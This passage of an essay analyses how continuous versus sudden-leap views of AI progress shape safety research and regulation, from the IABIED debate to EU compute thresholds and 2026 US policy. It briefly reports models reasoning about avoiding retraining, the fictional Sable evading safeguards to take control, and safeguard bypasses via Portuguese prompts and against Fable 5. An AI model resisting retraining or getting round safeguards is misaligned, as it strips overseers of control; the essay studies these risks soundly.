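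A smooth takeoff can also be very fast. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, published a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson based on the growth of computing power. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander pointed out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody should try to ski down it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write for the AI Futures Project, likewise extends existing trends until AI speeds up its own development and, in one ending, kills everyone.

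| How catastrophe might happen | Does it need a sudden leap? |
|---|---|
| One AI improves itself and overpowers everyone else | Yes, or rivals would be nearly as strong |
| Obedience fails as an AI's abilities spread to new fields | Yes, if developers are to get no useful warning |
| AI research speeds up until people can't keep up | No, but it needs very fast progress |
| People gradually hand control to AI with slightly wrong goals | No |

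MIRI often argues that nobody will get a second chance after losing control of an AI strong enough to take over the world. Christiano agrees that people must get the first "critical" try right. But *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that experiments and failures before the critical try can't teach us anything. If progress is gradual, the critical try still comes only once, but people can practise for it on systems that are almost as capable.

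### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

That distinction became the main dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. They ask governments to halt the race to build one and to outlaw owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost more than $200,000, but companies use tens of thousands to train a frontier model.

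In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier objected that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, which it covers in two sentences of the introduction and doesn't really defend. The book warns that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", but Collier thought people would get several if progress was continuous, because they could learn from each system's failures. She also noted that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas by 2025 it had spent years there.

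Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately avoided relying on a fast takeoff. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until it has taken control. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People's earlier work on spacecraft and asteroids is relevant, but they have time for only one attempt to deflect it.

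In the comments under Harms's reply, Collier conceded that her term had been too extreme. She still thought the scenario required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AI. Sable's developers let it think for 16 hours overnight, and its way of thinking changes so much that their safeguards stop working. She also doubted that any level of intelligence is enough by itself to take over the world. Designing a biological weapon, for example, may take many slow experiments in a real laboratory.

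Another commenter thought Collier had misread the scenario. The book mentions models that were already thinking in 2024 about how to avoid retraining, so Sable's ideas aren't new. Sable succeeds because it is more capable. Its abilities come from three technical advances at once, and the commenter argued that real training runs also combine advances. Real safeguards have failed in similar ways. Companies trained models to refuse requests for drug recipes in English, but users sometimes got round this by asking in Portuguese.

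The dispute is partly about how strong a claim Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove. Collier agrees that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and the asteroid comparison supports that without assuming a sudden leap. But the book's title says that everyone *will* die. Being sure of that requires knowing that nothing people learn from weaker AI will be enough to prevent it. A sudden leap would be a good reason to think so. Without one, the claim depends on how well safety research goes over the coming years, which nobody can know for certain.

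The philosopher William MacAskill raised the same problem in an exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill quoted MIRI's view that present safety work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, and asked how anyone could be so confident of that, especially if researchers will have help from AI nearly as capable as they are. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and preferred to try many partial remedies at once.

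Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the argument for certain death works if someone builds a superintelligence in a world that looks like today's. He used to make that argument, before he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. If weaker AI transforms the world first, people may face superintelligence with much better tools than they have now, or in much greater chaos.

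### What does predicting a leap do for researchers?

The most obvious gain is attention. Collier noted that Alexander and Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less sure of its main claim. Many people who work on AI risk welcomed anything that got the public to take it seriously, and a title claiming only an unacceptable chance that we might all die would probably have reached fewer readers.

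The same certainty made the book easy to criticize. Bensinger complained that MacAskill had ignored how much the two sides agreed on, including that governments should monitor computing power and that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around a much stronger claim, so reviewers were right to respond to it. The book's potential allies spent much of the autumn arguing about whether doom was certain, though its likelihood matters more to a government.

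Predicting a leap has also affected MIRI's standing. Collier credits Yudkowsky with founding the field and thinks most people in it are probably there because of him. But MIRI has become isolated, partly because it considers most other safety research hopeless. If a leap will make today's experiments useless, an international halt is almost the only policy left, and MIRI is the best-known group calling for one. If progress is continuous, people who study current models have good reason to continue, and donors have good reason to fund them.

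Safety researchers don't seem to need to predict a sudden leap to raise money, because donors who worry about AI can worry about a continuous takeoff too. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has given grants to MIRI and published Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff.

Some of the benefit has gone to the companies that Yudkowsky wants to stop. Transformer's *Book Review* calls his warnings about the power of AI "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and mentions a young Greg Brockman, who later helped found OpenAI. Yudkowsky himself set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, before he decided that it would probably kill everyone.

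### GPT-5 and the leap that didn't come

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after months of hype, and many users were disappointed. Two days later, David Sacks of the White House posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that people worried about AI had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would leave the others behind, but that the leading models were converging in performance.

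GPT-5's reception was weak evidence for this. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end, so one unexciting release fits his view about as well as it fits Christiano's. OpenAI had done more than any safety researcher to raise expectations for GPT-5, yet Sacks used the disappointment against people who wanted stricter rules for companies like OpenAI. Progress didn't stall either, since scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at the same rate.

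In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported a surge of interest in their work after the release of GPT-5. They called this strange, even though they are sceptical of superintelligence themselves, and asked how good people's evidence had been if one product update could change their views on the future of AI. They thought GPT-5 mattered mostly as a product. Hardly anyone had been using reasoning models, and their use rose dramatically because GPT-5 chose automatically when to use one.

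People who predict a leap have a deeper problem with credibility, which Soares has admitted. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence that its obedience will last, because he expects such answers right up until the sharp left turn. Sceptics are therefore "liable to remain skeptical until it's too late". Soares called this inconvenient and said it wasn't a trick to protect his theory. He may well be right, but outsiders are likely to lose patience with a theory if years of good behaviour by models can't count against it.

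### The pause letter and the lawsuit

Campaigners have to act before researchers settle the takeoff debate. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

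The letter opposed the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not AI research in general. This is a discontinuity framing, in which training a bigger model is a gamble because abilities may appear without warning. A few weeks later, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed most such jumps to the way abilities were scored. Their finding weakened the letter's wording more than its case, because a company may not know how to control a model's abilities even if they grow smoothly.

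The letter got a great deal of publicity, but no major laboratory paused. Musk, who had given the institute $10 million in 2015, also stood to gain commercially. Two weeks before the letter appeared, he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which would have benefited if its rivals had stopped for six months. Most of the other signatories had no such interest, and the institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

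Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MacAskill has described talking in 2024 to someone who took AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double all charitable spending on AI safety. This person wouldn't contribute, because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered dumb and sure never to happen. MacAskill guessed that the Time article was a big part of the reason. This is one anecdote, and MacAskill told it while arguing against Yudkowsky's approach, but if his guess is right, the article may have cost the field a very large donor.

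By November 2026, campaigners could quote AI companies' own warnings against them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that takes no money from corporations or governments, joined other non-profits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the groups wanted the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

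Those warnings help the plaintiffs because an executive who has called AI a danger to humanity can't easily dismiss the same statement as scaremongering when it appears in a complaint. The plaintiffs also don't need to show that AI advanced in a sudden leap, since a company can knowingly build something dangerous gradually. But a general warning about what AI might do one day falls short of proving that selling it now is an unfair business practice.

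### Evolution, not revolution

Think tanks that oppose strict AI laws often begin by denying that AI is unprecedented. One example is *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies. The essay concedes that if AI really were like no earlier technology, the good outcomes of electricity and computers would be less comforting. It says the belief that AI is unique motivates much of the push for "stringent and global AI regulation".

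ITIF replies that the main ideas are old. The logic of neural networks dates from the 1940s and machine learning from the 1950s, and recent progress came mostly from more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. ITIF expects no single moment when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. It therefore argues for "evolutionary, not revolutionary" changes to the rules.

The history is mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Old ideas can have sudden effects once they get enough computing power, which is roughly ITIF's own account of recent AI. A technology can also develop slowly and still need strict rules. Cars improved a little every year, and governments still require driving licences and crash tests. ITIF would have to show that the specific laws it opposes do more harm than good, and the age of neural networks has little bearing on that.

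City Journal made a different case against the same laws. The magazine is published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank funded by donations. It described *AI 2027* as marketing for a "heavy-handed regulatory agenda" and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, funds the group behind the scenario. The article argued that AI progress was slowing because research fields tend to make quick gains early and then run out of easy problems. It also cited estimates that complying with existing AI rules would cost between $4 billion and $177 billion, a range so wide that it is hard to use.

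City Journal's criticism of *AI 2027* reverses the usual roles. The magazine complained that *AI 2027* assumes progress will keep compounding at its present rate or faster, which is a continuity framing, and based its own reassurance on an expected slowdown. Instead, the faster progress that began in 2024 continued. Someone who opposes AI laws because progress is slowing ought to become more sympathetic to them when it speeds up. A speed-up doesn't affect ITIF's argument much, which is an advantage for ITIF.

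### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in much more depth than ITIF that AI is a familiar kind of technology. In April 2025 they published "AI as Normal Technology" through the Knight First Amendment Institute, which Columbia University and the Knight Foundation set up and funded. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which leaves room for enormous change. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its economic effects to take decades.

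"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from what happens afterwards. Once a company has a better model, someone has to turn it into a useful product, and people and organisations have to learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. A sudden improvement in the model does little to speed up those later stages. In August 2024, for instance, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

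Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it had partly learned to spot patients whose doctors already suspected the disease. Failures like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly.

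Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a leap in capability and still expect gradual effects. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence because they think such restrictions would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Lawyers have found the phrase useful. The law professor Paul Ohm (2026), writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, called it a "rhetorical shrink ray" for grandiose claims. His main point is that the phrase puts the burden of proof on people who say the next few decades of AI will be unlike anything in history. He thinks the argument counts against early safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because legislators who act now would probably aim at the wrong problems.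 It doesn't count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Ohm is critical of the industry, and wishes Narayanan and Kapoor would say more about how AI makes a few companies and investors too powerful.

The two researchers have themselves gained from the framing. They wrote that the essay "quickly became the most influential thing either of us had ever done", renamed their newsletter after it, and are expanding it into a book for 2027. They didn't have to play AI down to achieve this, and the newsletter's previous name, *AI Snake Oil*, sounded much more dismissive.

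Like Soares, though, they hold a view that new models can hardly confirm or refute. They say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt them, just as GPT-5 shouldn't have made anyone agree with them, and they describe their central claim as almost tautological. The speed of adoption is a better test than the release of new models. Their essay called AI's effect on real-world software engineering modest, but by 2026 some companies were writing very little code by hand. Programming may be a special case, since computers can check much of the work and programmers can start using a new tool right away. If hospitals and law firms change as quickly, that would suggest the essay's timetable is too slow.

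Critics also reply that a technology can spread slowly and still be extraordinary, because the pace of adoption depends partly on the institutions adopting it. Earlier machines helped people carry out their plans, whereas AI may increasingly do the planning, and a slow start wouldn't make that ordinary. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly over whether AI will improve itself into a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of the obstacles are outside the machine, in the testing, laws and habits that limit what people let it do, and that a cleverer design can't remove them.

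That answer is convincing for hospitals but much less so for criminals. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, but someone using AI to break into the hospital's computers can skip all that. Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can coherently accept their economic case without accepting their safety case, and their evidence of slow adoption mostly supports the economic one. It doesn't undercut Yudkowsky's old point about self-driving cars, that regulators can delay useful machines for years without delaying dangerous ones.

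## How does the framing decide what the law covers?

AI laws apply only to some models, so a company that presents a new model as a small step can often argue that the strictest duties don't apply to it. A model that looks like a leap gives governments a reason to write new rules. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. A year later, alarm over Mythos Preview led the US government to order a secret test for dangerous models.

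### Why the law needs a line

Computing power, training data and test scores vary by degree, but a company usually either has a legal duty, such as filing a report, or it doesn't. Legislators therefore set a *regulatory threshold*, the level of compute, capability or change above which a duty applies. Wherever they set it, some nearly identical models will fall on opposite sides.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for the training compute of a large language model:

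*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 25 trillion tokens, it needs 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes its heaviest duties. The two models differ only in how much text they were trained on. Companies also can't measure compute exactly, so the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

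A legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is arbitrary, like a minimum driving age, because neither marks the exact point where the danger changes. Such a line can still be useful, but people accept it more readily if they believe that something important changes nearby.

### What do the current rules measure?

Some rules measure computing power. Others measure what a model can do in tests, or how far it has changed from an earlier model.

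| Rule | Where the line is | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | The basic duties plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
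| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports |
| EU test for modified models | An outside company uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | That company takes on a provider's duties, often only for what it changed |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | A classified measure of hacking ability | The developer may give the government up to 30 days' early access |

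The EU's upper threshold covers far more models than the American laws do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and only three above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true numbers are probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Outsiders have guessed 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos Preview. The American laws also have a revenue condition, so a start-up with little revenue could train an enormous model and escape the main duties.

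European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has such capabilities. A company above the threshold can try to prove that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model harmless. The Commission also expects the required level of capability to rise as AI improves, so a company can win an exemption by showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

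Testing capability directly may not be fairer than counting FLOP, because the result depends on which test is used and when someone runs it. A law covering models that finish the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in at least half of attempts would have exempted the early version of Mythos Preview but covered the later one.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, which it said beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. It did not publish a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". No law required a system card at the time, so OpenAI was applying its own standard for which models needed one. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September.

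OpenAI's claim was defensible because it already sold reasoning models, and a model can greatly improve on the one it replaces without being the company's best. GPT-4.1 was a big improvement on GPT-4o, scoring 21.4 points more on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Even allowing for the benchmark's faulty problems, that suggests a real gain in programming, a skill that overlaps with finding and exploiting software flaws.

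The weakness of OpenAI's reasoning is that the frontier moves quickly, so a model's rank is a poor measure of the risk that a safety report is supposed to describe. At the recent pace, a model five points behind the record on Epoch AI's index is about as capable as the model that held the record four months earlier. A safety report on that earlier model may not describe the new one well, because different training can produce different faults.

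OpenAI saved some work and perhaps some time, but drew criticism from parts of the AI community. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the model to write a report. The episode matters more for what it suggests about future laws. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal duty to publish a system card when a model is "materially more capable" in some dangerous area than any covered model the company has deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. Under that wording, OpenAI could probably still have argued that GPT-4.1 needed no report.

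### Do small upgrades add up?

Under EU law, whether an upgraded model counts as new depends on who upgrades it. If the original developer trains its model further, the result is still the same model, however much it improves. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes such work as "never a new model". The developer creates a new model only by starting a new pretraining run. Reasoning models raised scores in 2024 partly through heavier reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a developer could make a similar leap without legally creating a new model.

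The developer would still have to keep its documentation current and continue assessing systemic risks, but it might gain time. For models they released in the EU before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date throughout a model's life. An upgrade that counts as the same model therefore appears to have the later deadline too.

When a company modifies another developer's model, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company then upgrades it four times, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. Each upgrade is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though together they use 3.2 × 10²⁵.

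| Upgrade | Share of the original's compute, counted alone | Share of the original's compute, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 53% |
| 3 | 27% | 80% |
| 4 | 27% | 107% |

If each upgrade counts separately, the company never crosses the threshold, even though it ends up using more compute than the original developer did. If the upgrades are counted together, it crosses the threshold with the second one. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and give no rule for adding up successive modifications.

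Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total of compute anyway, because the Commission elsewhere stresses cumulative compute and a model's whole life cycle. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes an approach in which the EU's AI Office would have added the original model's compute to the modification's in one case, when the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold.

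A second gap is that the test compares a modification with the "original model", and a company that upgrades an upgrade might claim that the latest version is the original. Each upgrade could then use just under a third of the running total, and four upgrades would multiply that total by almost (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2.

The original developer can't use either argument to stay below the systemic-risk threshold, because the compute it adds later counts toward the model's total. If it trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 3 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

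The Commission had good reason to be lenient with outsiders, since most of them change a model only slightly and heavy paperwork would discourage small companies from building on other people's work. It also said that few modifications met the one-third test in 2025 and that it might revise the test later. But compute is a poor measure of change when a method that uses little compute can teach a model something important. Comparing the original model's answers with the modified model's would measure the change more directly, though someone would have to decide how much difference makes a model new.

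Presenting a model as similar to an earlier one can also help a company avoid outside evaluation. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must normally bring in independent evaluators for their most powerful models. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on that part of the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". But CSIS notes that companies can skip the independent evaluation if a model is similar enough to one already considered safe, or if they can't find suitable experts.

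### The "unexpected capabilities" argument

The best-known early case for regulating frontier models depended on a discontinuity. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably as developers build more capable models, and that developers may not notice them until after release, which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem". The group included Robert Trager, Miles Brundage (then at OpenAI), and people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

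If nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, regulators have to examine every model above some threshold before its release and keep monitoring it afterwards. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licences for the most advanced models. Compute is a suitable measure for the threshold because companies know roughly how much they will use before training begins.

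Schaeffer and colleagues' work on emergent abilities weakened the first part of the argument, but the second part doesn't depend on jumps, because testers can also overlook an ability that grew smoothly.

OpenAI itself called for licences in 2023. Licensing usually favours companies that can afford the lawyers and the tests, so the argument would have helped established developers if governments had followed it fully, but they mostly didn't. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold that most American state bills still use as their reference point. But CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million to train, and would have required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Newsom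 vetoed it. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure and dropped the shutdown rule.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration repealed Biden's AI order and opposed state AI laws, but Mythos Preview made it reconsider. According to CSIS, the White House began to explore government review of models before release for the first time under this administration, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe".

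By late May an order was ready and the White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

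Trump signed a very similar order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

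The abandoned draft was stronger than the signed order mainly because it gave the government 90 days instead of 30. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14, and that the signed order gave the commerce secretary a role in consultations. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licences. The campaign against the draft therefore saved developers 60 days, which is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

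When the cutoff score is secret, a company can't tell the public that its model falls below it, and outsiders can't check whether the agency applied it fairly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling anyone.

Participation is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". Both criticisms could be right, because security agencies may get an early look at powerful hacking tools even if the public ends up no safer.

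### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could take a model off the market without any published test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control directive arrived on June 12, three days after the model's release. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

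The government's letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic later said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic defended itself with a continuity framing. It said that the researchers' method had exposed only simple, known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, new releases would halt across the industry. Yet in the same month, its chief executive wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of strategic consequence.

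Both claims could be true, since a powerful model can have a harmless weakness. But officials who believe a model is a leap have reason to treat even a small weakness in its safeguards as serious. We don't know how much Anthropic's own description of the Mythos models influenced them.

Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. According to MeriTalk, the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Competitors gained less from Anthropic's restrictions than they might have. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

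Anthropic now makes a similar distinction between its own products. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. A compute threshold can't distinguish the two products because they share their training. A law that treated them differently would have to regulate safeguards and access.

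### Aviation-style testing and a speed limit

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei combined the two framings to argue for stricter law. AI had improved along a predictable curve for more than a decade, but until 2026 it was hard to show legislators a danger that already existed. He thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. In his view, Mythos Preview changed the evidence available to legislators and justified binding rules.

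Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. Outside experts would test powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

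Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, and the spending condition would include a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has little AI revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a small number of developers would qualify.

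The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking releases. One of its options would require the agency to go to court. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own judgement of the danger. The framework still goes further than a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

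In November Amodei proposed a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would build better AI with little or no human help. A limit on speed is harder to write than a limit on size. Anthropic's speed-up with Mythos Preview was 1.86 or 4.3 times, depending on the starting date, so under a legal maximum of three, the company's choice of date would have decided whether it complied.

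AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when anyone may develop AI above a specified capability level. Under that definition, regulators wouldn't have to calculate a rate of progress, but they would need reliable tests and a way to tell what companies were building in private.

Some researchers doubt there is anything to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complains of a "hype train", and another critic, Giansiracusa, expects AI simply to keep progressing. If they are right, companies would rarely reach the speed limit, and it would have little effect on them beyond the required monitoring. Their doubts are therefore a stronger argument against the warning about self-improving AI than against the limit.

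### Is compute the right thing to measure?

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom made the classic objection that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that a law that ignored them could give people "a false sense of security". The EU's way of counting training compute could also miss such models. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called *distillation*, need not count the compute used to train the large one. The count also excludes the compute a model uses to reason through a problem before answering.

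The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it as practical. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can easily estimate before the large training run begins. A small developer can find out that it is exempt without paying for tests. A capability test gives a firm answer only once there is a model to test, and by then the developer has paid for training and may want to release the model quickly.

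Anthropic took a middle position on SB 53, calling the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. That seems right, because compute is useful for choosing which models to examine but doesn't show whether they are safe. The EU's rebuttable presumption and Amodei's proposal both use it roughly this way.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't promised to. A continuity framing supports raising the threshold, because a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer exceptional. But an ordinary model in 2026 can do things that would have alarmed regulators in 2023,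 and raising the threshold would free its developer from the heaviest duties even if the danger had not changed.

### Who gains from where the line falls?

Small developers gain most from revenue and spending conditions, which exempt them regardless of what they build. Probably in response to DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model, New York's legislators planned a separate threshold for distilled models of $5 million in computing costs, but they removed it from the final act. Removing it spared small developers but left a gap in the public's protection. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose ways to handle smaller developers that posed a catastrophic risk, but that clause was also removed. In Europe, the Commission can still designate a small model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

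Almost any threshold that legislators are likely to set would cover large companies, so these companies gain more from light duties than from a higher threshold. Drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation. Legislators removed the requirement from both, in New York after fierce opposition, though a newer Illinois law includes it. Large companies may also find it easier to comply with a classified test. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider which staff will need security clearances, which is a bigger burden for a company of twenty people than for OpenAI.

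On paper, the EU gives the public the widest protection, with rules that cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But almost every rule that depends on a new release gives companies a reason to call the release minor. Anthropic's framework contains a partial remedy, a risk report at least every six months that covers all the models a company offers to outsiders and any much riskier ones it uses internally. Because the report is due on a schedule, a company can't avoid it by calling its latest model a small upgrade.

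## Which dangers get attention under each framing?

Researchers who expect AI to improve steadily favour testing and repairing today's models, while those who expect a leap put more weight on theory, on safeguards prepared in advance and on halting development. Both groups can overlook dangers that build up slowly and can't be traced to a single model. Some critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. Experiments with 10,800 people found little sign of this, though the results are weaker evidence about legislators, newsrooms and donors.

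### What should safety researchers work on?

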